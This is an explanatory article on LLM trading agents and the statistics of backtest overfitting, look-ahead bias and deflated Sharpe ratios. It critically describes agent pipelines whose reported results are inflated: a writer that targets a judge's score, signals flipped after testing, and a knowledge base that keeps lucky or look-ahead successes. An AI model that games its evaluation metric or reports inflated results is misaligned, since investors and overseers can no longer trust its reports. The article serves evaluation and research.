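# Autonomous AI agents in financial decision-making: spurious signals, overfitting and dependence on the knowledge base

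## How an agent produces and tests a trading signal

A financial AI agent is a program that runs a large language model in a loop. The model reads market data and notes from earlier work, proposes a way to choose investments, receives the result of a test on past prices, and then makes another proposal. Quantitative investors, who choose assets using formulas and computer models, followed much the same process with human researchers long before language models existed. Since 2023, academic groups, and then investment firms, have used language models for more and more of the steps.

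Prices are so noisy that a worthless trading rule will often look profitable on past data. Human researchers have always had this problem, but an agent can make it worse by trying thousands of rules, saving the ones that happened to score well and using those as templates for the next thousand. How much of an agent's reported profit is real therefore depends on how it searched for rules and tested them.

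### A signal scored by hand

What a research agent usually produces is a signal, which investors also call an alpha or a factor: a formula or short program that gives each asset a score, with a higher score meaning a higher expected return. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Alpha-GPT*, define it as a function with predictive power over excess return or risk. *Chain-of-Alpha* (2025) adds that the signal should explain or forecast returns beyond what exposure to the general market explains. Wang and colleagues give a one-line example:

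score = −(close − open) / ((high − low) + 0.001)

The inputs are one share's opening, closing, highest and lowest prices on one day. The fraction measures the price change from open to close relative to the day's full price range, and the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the price doesn't move. The minus sign makes the signal a bet on reversal, so a share that rose gets a low score on the theory that it will fall back. Here are four invented shares on a Monday.

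| Share | Open | High | Low | Close | Score | Return on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 104 | 99 | 103 | −0.6 | −1% |
| B | 50 | 51 | 48.5 | 49.5 | +0.2 | −1% |
| C | 20 | 20.2 | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.6 | +2% |
| D | 80 | 82 | 77 | 81 | −0.2 | 0% |

Share A rose by 3 within a range of 5, so its score is −3/5.001, or about −0.6. The correlation between the last two columns measures how well the scores predicted the returns. Both columns average zero, so the correlation can be calculated from three sums. The products of score and return add up to 1.6, the squared scores to 0.8 and the squared returns to 6, which gives 1.6/√(0.8 × 6), or about 0.73. The information coefficient (IC) is the average of this daily correlation over all the dates in the test. If Tuesday's scores and Wednesday's returns had a correlation of −0.67, the IC over the two days would be 0.03.

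That is a realistic size. *AQuA* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an IC of around 0.03 for the typical formula its agent selected. In *Alpha-GPT*, the twenty best formulas for each trading idea averaged about 0.01 as the language model first wrote them, and between 0.02 and 0.03 after an automated search had refined them. A signal this weak is almost useless for any single share, and earns money only across hundreds of shares and many days. It is also smaller than the noise in a single day's correlation. With 500 unrelated shares, a signal of no value would still typically show a correlation about 0.045 above or below zero.

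A backtest simulates the trades an investor would have made using the signal. Suppose an investor with $100 buys $50 of C, the top scorer, on Tuesday morning and sells $50 of A short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. By the evening, C has gained $1.00 and the short sale $0.50, a return of 1.5%. Opening and closing both positions takes about $200 of trades. At 10 basis points (0.1%) of the amount traded, this costs $0.20 and reduces the return to 1.3%.

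Monday's score requires Monday's closing price, which isn't known until trading stops, so the simulated investor has to wait for Tuesday's open to trade. A single line of code that makes the backtest buy at Monday's close would introduce look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the simulated moment.

Suppose five days of this trading return +1.3%, −1.1%, +0.6%, −0.7% and +0.4% after costs. The average is 0.1% and the standard deviation is 0.98%. The Sharpe ratio is the average return, usually minus the return on a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation. Ignoring the risk-free rate, the ratio here is about 0.10 a day, or 1.6 a year after multiplying by the square root of 252, the number of trading days in a year. *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule of thumb that a ratio above 2 is very good and above 3 is excellent, so 1.6 looks respectable.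 But without trading costs the same five days would have given 4.8, and if the first day had returned 0.8% instead of 1.3%, the ratio would have been zero.

An investor who sees 1.6 will want to improve on it, perhaps by using a five-day range, excluding small companies, or holding positions for a week. Each evaluation of one candidate on past data is a trial, and the data used for these trials is the search period. After enough trials, some version will score well because it fits accidents of those dates, which is overfitting, and its score will not hold up on new dates. The usual protection is a held-out period, used only to judge the result after the search is over. For a model of US shares, Guo and colleagues trained on data from 2010 to 2019, left out 2020 as a buffer, and tested the finished model on 2021 to 2025. They used the last part of the training years to choose among versions.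 For their separate system, which writes signals for cryptocurrencies, they report only scores from the data that guided the search, and they acknowledge that the final selection still has to be tested on a held-out period.

### Agents that write signals and agents that trade

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading*, reviewed 27 papers and found two basic designs. In one, the language model writes signals that a separate system trades on. In the other, the model itself outputs "buy", "hold" or "sell".

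In Alpha-GPT, one of the signal writers, a person types a trading idea in ordinary language and the model turns it into formulas. A search program then recombines and mutates the formulas, keeping those that score best, and the person reads the results and asks for changes. AQuA needs less human direction. A manager model plans each run and assigns tasks to six specialist agents, including one that proposes signals, one that scores them and one that keeps the records. The agents build their formulas from a fixed set of operations.

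Some agents make trading decisions directly. *FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that reads news and company reports about one company, consults a layered memory, and decides each day whether to buy, sell or hold a single share of its stock. TradingAgents divides the work among roles in a simulated firm. Analysts write reports, an optimistic and a pessimistic researcher debate them, a trader decides, and a risk team and a fund manager review the decision.

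The two designs differ in how easily they can be tested and inspected. Researchers can run a formula on decades of prices with little computation, and anyone can read it. An agent that trades directly has to call the model again for every simulated day. TradingAgents makes 11 model calls and more than 20 tool calls per prediction, which is why Xiao and colleagues tested it on only three months, January to March 2024. Its Sharpe ratio on Apple shares was 8.21, far above their own threshold for "excellent". They checked the trading record and attributed the ratio to the small number of setbacks in that period. That may well be right, but if so, the ratio reflects the period at least as much as the agent. The annual figures also need care, because the results list an annual return of 30.5% beside a three-month return of 26.6%, which would compound to more than 150% over a year.

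Running too many trials is mainly a risk for agents that write signals, because they can test thousands of formulas. The risk also applies to agents that trade directly, because their designers choose between configurations. Yu and colleagues, for example, compared several language models, memory sizes and attitudes to risk. Any such comparison counts as a trial if it uses the same dates as the reported result.

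Information from the future is a greater risk for agents that trade directly than for those that write formulas. If a model has to decide whether to buy Tesla shares in January 2023, its training data may include what happened to Tesla in February. A formula doesn't store later prices, but the model that wrote it may have chosen it because its training text described it as a success. FinMem also has a phase that deliberately shows the agent the next day's price change so that it can learn which news mattered. The test phase withholds those prices. This is legitimate as long as the first phase ends before the second begins.

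Both designs also keep records that can mislead them. FinMem adds five points to the importance score of any memory it identifies as pivotal to a successful investment, and important memories can move to a layer where they fade more slowly. The agent can therefore retain the reasons for a trade that succeeded by luck.

Many studies of trading agents do not report trading costs. Ding and colleagues noted in 2024 that few studies counted them. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), which screened the literature up to 30 September 2026, found that 47 of 80 systems tested in closed-loop trading reported explicit costs, and 50 of the 80 reported a chronological split between earlier and later data. That is an improvement, but the other 30 systems did not report such a split, which is a basic detail of their tests.

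### QuantAgent's two loops

*QuantAgent* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, February 2024) describes a system for writing trading signals that makes a good working example. It combines a writer, a reviewer, a market test and a store of past results, which later systems still use in some form. It ran on an early-2024 version of GPT-4, so its performance can't be used to judge current models.

Each record in the knowledge base holds the code of one signal, the trading idea behind it, its performance figures and the reviews it received. The knowledge base starts empty.

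A language model first supplies a trading idea in words, which goes into a context buffer, a running file of everything produced so far. The writer, another language model with its own instructions, searches the knowledge base for related records, adds them to the buffer and drafts the code for a signal. A third language model, the judge, retrieves its own records, scores the draft and writes a review with suggestions. The review goes into the buffer, and the writer drafts again. This inner loop stops when the score reaches a set threshold or the number of drafts reaches a set limit. In both cases it passes on the latest draft, even if that draft scored below the threshold.

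The outer loop runs that draft's code on the market data, measures the result, stores code and result together in the knowledge base, and starts the inner loop again with the enlarged store. Wang and colleagues call this stage the real environment and compare its results to a standard of truth, while the judge is quick and needs few resources but is less precise. The real environment is, however, a backtest on 500 mainland Chinese shares with daily prices and volumes from 2023, so the agent learns from one year of history, which it can use any number of times. The main measures are the IC, as defined above, and the Sharpe ratio. Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that, under certain assumptions, the two loops together approach the best possible behaviour, and they report that the signals improved as records accumulated.

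### Where error enters the loop

Each pass through the outer loop is at least one trial. The inner loop's drafts are not trials, because the judge scores them without running them on prices. But they still depend on the search period, because the writer and the judge both receive the results of earlier backtests on it. The number of backtests therefore understates how much the final signal depends on that one year.

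Other systems add trials in less obvious places. AQuA backtests each signal both in the direction its hypothesis predicts and in reverse, then keeps the cleaner result. Guo and colleagues reason that a formula may contain real information even if the agent guessed the sign wrongly. That is true, but choosing the sign after testing also lets a system report a positive figure for nearly any formula, including a worthless one. Reversing the formula in the example above, for instance, turns a correlation of −0.67 into +0.67.

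Information from the future can enter a test through the code, the data or the language model. Timing errors in code are easy to miss, as an example signal printed by Wang and colleagues shows. The signal averages a measure of each share's daily price swing over 14 days, and gives a positive score when the day's high exceeds the previous day's high by more than one and a half times that average. This measure usually compares the day's prices with the previous close. The data field already holds the previous close, but the code shifts it back another day, so the comparison uses the close from two days earlier. The program still runs without an error message. This error only makes the information older, so it does not give the signal an unfair advantage in the test.

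If the line that fetches yesterday's high shifted the data in the opposite direction, it would request tomorrow's high. QuantAgent's software offers some protection against this error because it runs the code for one date at a time on a window of past data and uses only the last row of the output. However, it doesn't protect against information the model retains from its training. OpenAI released that version of GPT-4 in January 2024, after the test year had ended.

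The knowledge base can then carry one mistake into many later signals. Guo and colleagues describe how an agent writes code that accidentally uses future data, a reviewing agent misses the error because the code looks sensible, the high score enters the records as a success, and later rounds build on it. In QuantAgent, the judge consults the same knowledge base as the writer, so a false success could affect both the next signal and the standard by which the judge reviews it. The update step includes sanity checks on new records, which may well catch broken or irrelevant entries, but a signal that did well in a backtest by luck is neither and could pass them.

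The last weak point is the score. In the inner loop, the writer works towards the judge's threshold, which code can reach by merely resembling a good signal. The outer loop measures predictive accuracy, which leaves out the cost of acting on the prediction. In the four-share example, costs took two thirds of the average profit, but the IC would have been the same at any level of cost.

### How firms use these agents in 2026

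The best-documented commercial case is Man Group, a London-based investment manager with roughly $250 billion in assets. Its quantitative equity unit, Man Numeric, had begun using a system that generates trading ideas, codes them and backtests them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Man Group Says Agentic AI Is Now Devising Quant Trading Signals* (2025). The firm calls it AlphaGPT, but it is different from the academic system Alpha-GPT. Hedgeweek's *Man Group deploys agentic AI for quant signal discovery* reports that Man Group's system had already produced several dozen signals that the firm approved for live trading.

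By June 2026, agents were part of ordinary research at Man Group. FIA's *Man Group's Forterre* (2026) reports that Antoine Forterre, the company's chief financial and operating officer, told an industry conference on 17 June that it had trained agents to work as quantitative researchers. They search 40 years of data for predictors of investment performance, alongside human colleagues. Smaller firms use agents in similar ways. Shanghai Minority Asset Management, a former stock picker, has agents look for signals on their own, according to The Straits Times' *China quant funds draw billions as AI trounces human traders*.

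People still decide which signals reach the market. AlphaGPT proposes, codes and backtests a signal before any human sees the output, according to the introduction to AI Street's *Inside Man Group’s AlphaGPT*, an interview with the Man Numeric portfolio manager Ziang Fang. Fang himself describes more human involvement, saying that people review every step and developers read the code line by line before the firm uses it. An investment committee then applies its thresholds, and once a signal is trading the firm compares live results with the research. The agent must state an economic reason for the signal in advance and keep to it. Man Numeric forbids both its agents and its staff to reverse a signal after seeing the result, a step AQuA takes routinely.

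Agents that trade directly have made less progress with real money. Bloomberg's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, from May 2026, reported that financial firms used language models almost everywhere else but kept a human involved in trades. A fund called AI Clarity gives its agents a larger role than most. The Insider's *Бывшие управляющие Capital Group и Goldman Sachs запускают хедж-фонд* reported in November that the agents choose 80 to 100 large American companies and decide when to buy and sell, while the founders set limits and approve the trades. The founders have been running the fund with their own money since August, and outside clients can join early next year.

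In Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI could succeed, but gains may flow to capital and early adopters* (2026), Gregory Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, discussed how AI changes the investment process. Bond said that if a firm generates a thousand ideas instead of ten, the best-looking one is more likely to be a fluke, so each idea has to meet a higher standard of proof. Bond added that asking more questions does not make market evidence accumulate any faster.

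## Why the best of many tested signals looks profitable

A short formula quantifies Gregory Bond's comparison of ten ideas with a thousand. It gives the Sharpe ratio an investor should expect from the best of N tested signals when all of them are worthless, so a signal has to exceed that ratio to count as a real discovery.

### The expected best of N worthless signals

Suppose a signal has no predictive power and trading costs nothing. Its true Sharpe ratio is zero, but a backtest will almost never show zero, because the good and bad days of a limited period don't cancel out exactly. The measured ratio behaves like a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, called the spread below, is 1 divided by the square root of the number of years, so it is 1 for one year of data and 0.5 for four. Over one year, about one worthless signal in six will show a ratio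 above 1, and about one in 44 will show a ratio above 2, the level that Xiao and colleagues call very good.

A single worthless signal is therefore unlikely to look profitable. But an investor who tests 100 independent worthless signals has a 90% chance of finding at least one above 2.

The typical height of the best result follows from the same bell curve. Let q be the chance that one draw exceeds a certain level. The chance that all N draws stay below it is (1 − q)^N, which is close to e^(−Nq) when q is small. At the level where q = 1/N, this comes to 37%. At the higher level where q = 1/(Ne), it comes to 69%. The largest of many normal draws approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long right tail, and these two levels are enough to determine it. Its average lies a fraction γ of the way from the lower level to the higher, where γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant,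 about 0.577. Measured in spreads, the expected maximum is therefore

K(N) = (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For 100 trials the two levels are 2.33 and 2.68, so K is 2.53. The expected best Sharpe ratio is K times the spread.

| Independent worthless signals tested | Expected best Sharpe ratio, one year of data (equal to K) | Expected best Sharpe ratio, five years of data |
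|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 2.18 |

QuantAgent learned from only one year of price history. The TradingAgents test lasted three months. Over that period the spread in annualized Sharpe ratios is 2, so the best of ten worthless strategies would average about 3.1. Longer histories help a good deal, but even with five years of data, the expected best Sharpe ratio reaches 1.0 after only 45 independent trials.

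### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected maximum into a test. An ordinary significance test compares a strategy's Sharpe ratio with zero. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) compares it with SR₀, the ratio that luck alone would probably give the best of N trials:

SR₀ = √V × K(N)

DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ SR + ((γ₄ − 1)/4) SR²) )

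V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, SR is the Sharpe ratio of the best trial, T is the number of returns in its backtest, and Φ converts standard deviations into a probability. Both ratios in the second line are per period, so if the returns are daily, an annual ratio must first be divided by √252.

The denominator corrects for returns that aren't normally distributed. Skewness, γ₃, is negative when a strategy has many small gains and a few large losses. Kurtosis, γ₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme days are more common. Both matter because a strategy that collects small gains can look excellent for years, until a large loss reveals its true average return. When the Sharpe ratio is positive, negative skewness and high kurtosis both increase the denominator, which moves a result above one half closer to one half.

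*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a tutorial with code, gives the inputs for a worked example. A strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, and is the best of 100 trials whose Sharpe ratios had a variance of 0.5. Its returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10. A strategy with exactly that skewness and kurtosis would gain the same small amount on about eleven days in twelve and lose the same larger amount on the other days.

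The hurdle SR₀ is √0.5 × 2.53, or 1.79 a year. The strategy beats it by 0.71 a year, or 0.0448 a day, and multiplying the daily figure by √1,249 gives 1.58. The daily Sharpe ratio is 0.157, so the denominator is √(1 + 3 × 0.157 + 2.25 × 0.157²), or 1.24. Dividing 1.58 by 1.24 gives 1.28, which corresponds to a DSR of 0.90. This is below the customary threshold of 0.95, although a test against zero instead of SR₀ would have given a value above 0.9999. With normally distributed returns, the DSR would be 0.94. If the researcher reported only ten trials, it would be 0.99.

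The variance of the trials' ratios matters as much as the number of trials. Over five years, luck alone would produce a variance of about 0.2, so a variance of 0.5 suggests that some of the 100 strategies were better than others. But the formula treats all of the variance as luck. With a variance of 0.2, the same strategy would score 0.99, so a reader who sees only the final score can't tell whether the strategy was weak or the threshold was too high.

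People also misread the result by confusing a p-value with the probability that an investment works, one of five common errors listed in *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd). A DSR of 0.90 means that a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.79 would have shown a ratio below 2.5 in about 90% of such backtests. The probability that the strategy works also depends on how many of the candidates work.

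The formula treats returns as independent from day to day, but real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate expression for the error of a Sharpe ratio under those conditions. A larger problem is that the DSR does not check whether the backtest itself is valid. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gencay, 2026) deliberately included a strategy that used future prices and had a Sharpe ratio of 35. The strategy passed both the DSR and the probability of backtest overfitting.

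### The probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) proposed a measure that does not assume a normal distribution. It estimates how often the candidate that performs best on one half of the data falls below the median candidate on the other half.

The researcher lines up the returns of all N trials by date and cuts the dates into an even number of equal blocks. Half of the blocks are used to choose a winner and the other half to test it, and this is repeated for every possible split. There are six splits with four blocks and 12,870 with sixteen. In each split, the winner is the trial with the best Sharpe ratio on the selection half. The researcher then ranks it among all N trials on the test half, where rank 1 is the worst. Dividing that rank by N + 1 gives a relative rank ω between 0 and 1, and the logit ln(ω/(1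 − ω)) is negative when the winner ranks below the median. The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of splits whose logit is zero or negative.

An invented example has four signals and four quarterly blocks. It ranks the signals by total return instead of the Sharpe ratio to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Signal | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
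| W | +14% | −2% | −2% | −1% | +9% |
| X | +2% | +2% | +2% | +2% | +8% |
| Y | −2% | +3% | −1% | 0% | 0% |
| Z | −2% | −1% | +4% | −1% | 0% |

An ordinary backtest would pick W. In the three splits that use quarter 1 for choosing, W ranks first on the half used for choosing and last of the four on the other half, which gives it a relative rank of 1/5 and a logit of −1.39. In the other three splits, X ranks first and then second, with a relative rank of 3/5 and a logit of 0.41. Three of the six logits are negative, so the PBO is 50%.

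If every candidate is worthless, the winner's rank on the second half is random, and the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) should average about 50%. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting strategies with a PBO above 5%. They demonstrated the measure on 1,000 days of simulated random prices, testing 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and the PBO was 55%. They then added a real monthly pattern to a second simulated history. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was 1.54, which would have given an investor little reason to prefer it to the first, but the PBO fell to 13%.

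In another simulation, Bailey and colleagues mixed one good strategy with 99 others whose Sharpe ratios they had set to exactly zero over 1,000 days. The PBO was still 70–80% when the good strategy's Sharpe ratio was 1, but fell to 10–20% when it was 2. Doubling the history to 2,000 days lowered these ranges to 40–50% and 0–4% respectively, while doubling the number of trials raised both.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) describes a selection procedure, so it can be misleading about an individual strategy. If all the candidates are good and nearly equal, the winner's rank will be close to random and the PBO will be high, even though any of them would make money. Hiding failed trials or adding hopeless ones distorts the ranks. The PBO also can't detect market changes after the data ends.

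Agents create a further difficulty because they run guided searches, in which early results shape later candidates. The fiftieth signal may be based on how the first 49 scored over the whole search period. Neither half of the data is then new to it, so the PBO tends to be too low. Bailey and colleagues recommend including only the final result of each guided search, but few researchers run the many separate searches this requires. Gencay includes every recorded evaluation, which is easier to defend for a system that composes a complete new strategy at each step than for one that keeps refining the same strategy.

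### Correlated trials and repeated runs

The table of expected maxima assumes that trials are independent, but an agent's trials rarely are. For example, a momentum signal over 20 days and one over 21 days will make nearly the same trades. Their results rise and fall together, so testing both is only slightly more likely to produce a high result by chance than testing one.

The 8,800 monthly rules show how large the effect can be. Over 1,000 days, the best of 8,800 independent worthless rules should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.9. The actual best was 1.27, which is the expected best of about 100 independent rules. That 100 is a rough estimate, from one simulated history, of the effective number of trials, meaning the number of independent trials that would be expected to produce the same best result by chance.

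Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, found that a hundred trials in searches by language models amounted to only six to eight effectively independent return streams. K is between 1.3 and 1.5 for that many independent trials, compared with 2.53 for a hundred. Using the full count is therefore cautious, but it may reject some signals that deserve to pass.

Reducing the count of signals to allow for correlation can also produce the wrong hurdle. Suppose every pair among 100 worthless signals has a correlation of 0.8. The expected best Sharpe ratio over one year then falls from 2.53 to 1.13, roughly what five independent signals would give. But the correlation also pulls the signals' Sharpe ratios closer together, so their measured spread drops from 1 to 0.45, and 0.45 × 2.53 already gives 1.13. A researcher who used the measured spread and also reduced the count to five would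 correct for the correlation twice and set the hurdle at about half the correct value. The smaller count is right when the trials form a few tight clusters that differ widely from one another, because the spread then stays near 1.

Researchers often run an agent with several random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, to see how much its results vary. The number of seeds doesn't show how many strategies the agent tried. If each of five runs tests 100 independent worthless signals on one year of data and reports its best, the five reported ratios will still average about 2.5. If the researcher reports only the best run, that result is the best of 500 signals, and its expected ratio is 3.1.

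Close agreement between seeds also does not show that a result is reliable, because all five runs use the same price history and a lucky year helps every one of them. The variation between seeds measures the randomness of the agent but not that of the market, which is usually the larger problem.

### How many years a test needs

The simplest remedy for luck is more data, but its effect is slow. The t-statistic is the average return divided by its standard error, and for a Sharpe ratio it is approximately

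t = annual Sharpe ratio × √years

A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to the conventional 5% significance level for a single test. Rearranging the formula gives the number of years after which a strategy with a given true Sharpe ratio reaches a given t-statistic on average.

| True Sharpe ratio | Years to reach t = 2 | Years to reach t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 11 | 25 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 9 |
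| 2.0 | 1 | 2¼ |

These figures are optimistic, because a strategy whose t-statistic averages 2 will fall short of 2 about half the time. For an 80% chance of reaching 2, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about 22 years. Spreading the money over many unrelated bets shortens the time needed by raising the Sharpe ratio. Recording returns every hour instead of every day doesn't help, because the precision of an average return depends on the length of the period.

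The same arithmetic limits how much researchers can learn from a held-out period. Luck in the search period doesn't carry over to a held-out period that nobody has consulted before and that the researcher uses once, on one chosen strategy. Bailey and colleagues criticise held-out tests partly because they ignore the number of trials, but that objection is too strong in this case. Their other objections are stronger. Researchers usually know how markets behaved in the held-out years, and the period is often too short. With four years of held-out data, the standard error is 0.5, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 could easily have a measured ratio anywhere from −0.4 to 1.6.

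### The record of human research

Academic finance has been doing a slower version of this search since the 1960s, and economists have checked the results in detail. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016), in *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, argued that after hundreds of papers a new factor should need a t-statistic above 3.0, and that most claimed findings in financial economics are likely false. A t-statistic already adjusts for the length of the data, so the expected highest t-statistic among N independent worthless signals is K(N). For 400 such signals, K(N) is roughly 3.0, the same as the proposed threshold.

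The most direct check is to follow published predictors forward in time, as McLean and Pontiff did for 97 predictors from 80 studies in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016). For each predictor, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best scores and selling short the fifth with the worst. These portfolios earned an average of 0.58% a month in the original samples. Compared with that average, returns were 26% lower between the end of the sample and publication, and 58% lower after publication.

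Selection luck should disappear as soon as the sample ends, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on its effect. They attribute most of the later decline to investors who read the papers and traded on them. The decline was larger for predictors with high original returns and for those built only from prices and trading data, which many signal-writing agents use as inputs.

Chen and Zimmermann (2022), in *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, note that the first of these estimates is imprecise because the gap before publication is short. Alone, it is compatible with a bias of anywhere from nothing to 46%. Combining it with the distribution of t-statistics, they estimate the bias at only 10–15% of the original returns, and they report similar conclusions from other groups, including Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen. Of the 207 predictors they examined, 74 had t-statistics above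 4, and each of those would take about 16,000 trials to produce by chance. Their earlier paper, *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2018), estimated the bias at 12% and concluded that a t-statistic of 1.8 was a sufficient hurdle for predictors that had survived journal review.

Chen (2021), in *Most claimed statistical findings in cross-sectional return predictability are likely true*, gives a simple version of the argument. A computer search through 29,000 accounting ratios, without any theory, found absolute t-statistics above 2 for 33% of them. Luck alone would produce 5%. So out of every 1,000 ratios, 330 pass and at most 50 of those are flukes, meaning at least 85% of the passes are real. If economists with theories do at least as well as this search, the same minimum applies to their published findings. Using less favourable figures from other searches, Chen gets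 a minimum of 75%.

Researchers have judged the same literature both mostly false and mostly true. Chen finds that Harvey and colleagues' own estimates imply that between 9% and 35% of findings are false. The disagreement is over how to treat predictors that miss the higher hurdle. A predictor with a t-statistic of 2.5 fails a test at 3.0, but that only means the evidence is weaker than the test requires. Chen uses the word "false" more naturally, though an investor with money at stake may still prefer the stricter hurdle.

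*The False Discovery Rate in Finance* (López de Prado and Fabozzi, 2026) proves that nobody can identify the share of false findings from reported statistics alone when those statistics were selected from the results of a search. This weakens estimates that infer that share from published t-statistics. It applies less to Chen's calculation from the 29,000 ratios, which includes failures as well as successes, or to McLean and Pontiff's use of later data.

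A signal that truly predicts returns can still be useless to an investor. Chen cites later research finding that published strategies were no longer profitable in recent years after accounting for bid-ask spreads, the gap between buying and selling prices. Chen and Zimmermann also limit their favourable verdict to signals that rank shares against one another. They found that forecasts of the whole market's return replicated poorly, although they had only two large reviews to draw on. An agent that decides when to be in or out of the market is doing something closer to forecasting the whole market's return.

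### What changes when an agent runs the search

The record of human researchers is more reassuring than the first table in this section, largely because their tests covered more time. The original samples in McLean and Pontiff's study averaged 27 years. Over that period, the best of 1,000 independent worthless signals would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 0.63, compared with 3.26 over one year. An agent has the same protection if it searches decades of data, as Man Group's agents do, but almost none if it learns from a single year.

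Agents also weaken the argument that large t-statistics are unlikely to come from luck. Chance produces a t-statistic above 4 about once in 16,000 trials, so it would take more than a million trials to produce the 74 predictors above that level. That many trials is implausible for academics writing papers one at a time, but one of the mechanical searches that Chen reviews tested 2.4 million signals, and an agent connected to a fast backtest could approach such numbers. A t-statistic of 4 from a search of that size is weak evidence on its own.

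An agent that tests signals faster doesn't necessarily test more varied ones. Chen and Zimmermann needed 60 independent components to explain 90% of the variation in the returns of their 207 published predictors, while Gençay's agents produced six to eight independent streams from a hundred trials. The comparison is rough because the two methods of counting may differ, but it suggests that most of an agent's trials can be variations of a few ideas.

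Cost used to limit the number of trials, but it largely no longer does. Gençay, working as an independent researcher, ran 53 searches of a hundred candidates each for one paper. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay points out that an agent may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any results. A human researcher who ran those tests would at least remember that there were many.

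The count of trials doesn't have to be exact. Doubling it from 100 to 200 raises K only from 2.53 to 2.77, so miscounting by a factor of two does little harm. Treating the winner of a long search as the only strategy tested is a serious error, because it sets the hurdle at zero, which is right only for a signal that the researcher fixed in advance and tested once.

Agents make that error easy because many of their trials leave no obvious trace. When AQuA tests 100 formulas in both directions and keeps the better direction for each, the chance of a lucky result is about as high as if it had tested 200 formulas in one direction. A knowledge base may hold only the successful signals from earlier searches. If an operator abandons a disappointing run and restarts the agent on the same data, the trials from the abandoned run still count.

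## How information from the future enters a test

Even a signal that an investor tests only once can look profitable if the backtest uses information that nobody had on the simulated date. The corrections for luck don't detect this, as Gencay's planted strategy showed. Future information can enter through the data that the agent and its backtest use, or through the language model, whose training text may describe what happened after that date. Careful code can keep it out of the data, but there is no complete remedy yet for what the model learned in training.

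### Errors in the data

The table below shows six invented days of returns for one share. The rule is to hold the share after a day when it rose and sell it short after a day when it fell.

| Day | Share's return | Position based on the day before | Profit | Position based on the same day | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1% | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | −2% | long | −2% | short | +2% |
| 3 | −1% | short | +1% | short | +1% |
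| 4 | +2% | short | −2% | long | +2% |
| 5 | +1% | long | +1% | long | +1% |
| 6 | +2% | long | +2% | long | +2% |
| Total | | | 0% | | +8% |

The rule earns nothing when the backtest applies it correctly. In the last two columns, the code matches each day's position with the same day's return, so every trade wins. Omitting a single instruction that shifts a column by one day can cause this error, which has the same effect on any share. If daily returns are normally distributed noise, a strategy that always gets the day's direction right will show an annual Sharpe ratio of about 21.

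In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such errors by introducing them one at a time into a correct test. The correct test uses information up to one day's close, buys the top-scoring tenth of shares at the next day's open, and charges 5 basis points for trading. They ran it on 439 large US companies and 186 Chinese ones, with six kinds of forecasting model and test years from 2016 to 2024. For each error, they changed a single rule and recorded the change in the Sharpe ratio. The results below are for ridge regression, a simple linear model, with forecasts five days ahead.

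| Change to the test | US shares | Chinese shares |
|---|---|---|
| None (Sharpe ratio of the correct test) | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Rolling averages that reach three days into the future | +19.43 | +21.70 |
| Trades at the open that use the same day's high, low, close and volume | +21.65 | +26.16 |
| Inputs normalised over the whole sample | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Links between shares estimated from half a year on either side of the date | −0.05 | −0.05 |
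| Trades at the same close that completes the signal | −0.03 | −0.16 |

The first two errors raised this model's ratio in every test year. The other three had little effect on most models. Normalising an input means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Calculating these two numbers over the whole sample uses future data, but they contain little information about which share will rise tomorrow. This use of future data could matter more for a rule that buys an asset whenever its price is below average, because a whole-sample average partly reflects later prices.

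A Sharpe ratio of 20 is implausible enough to reveal an error, but smaller gains are easier to believe. Trading at the same close, the error described for the four-share example, raised the Sharpe ratio of one decision-tree model on Chinese shares from 0.93 to 1.41. Part of that gain may be chance, because the same change lowered the ratios of other models by up to 0.31. But a researcher who saw only the 1.41 would have no reason to look for a mistake.

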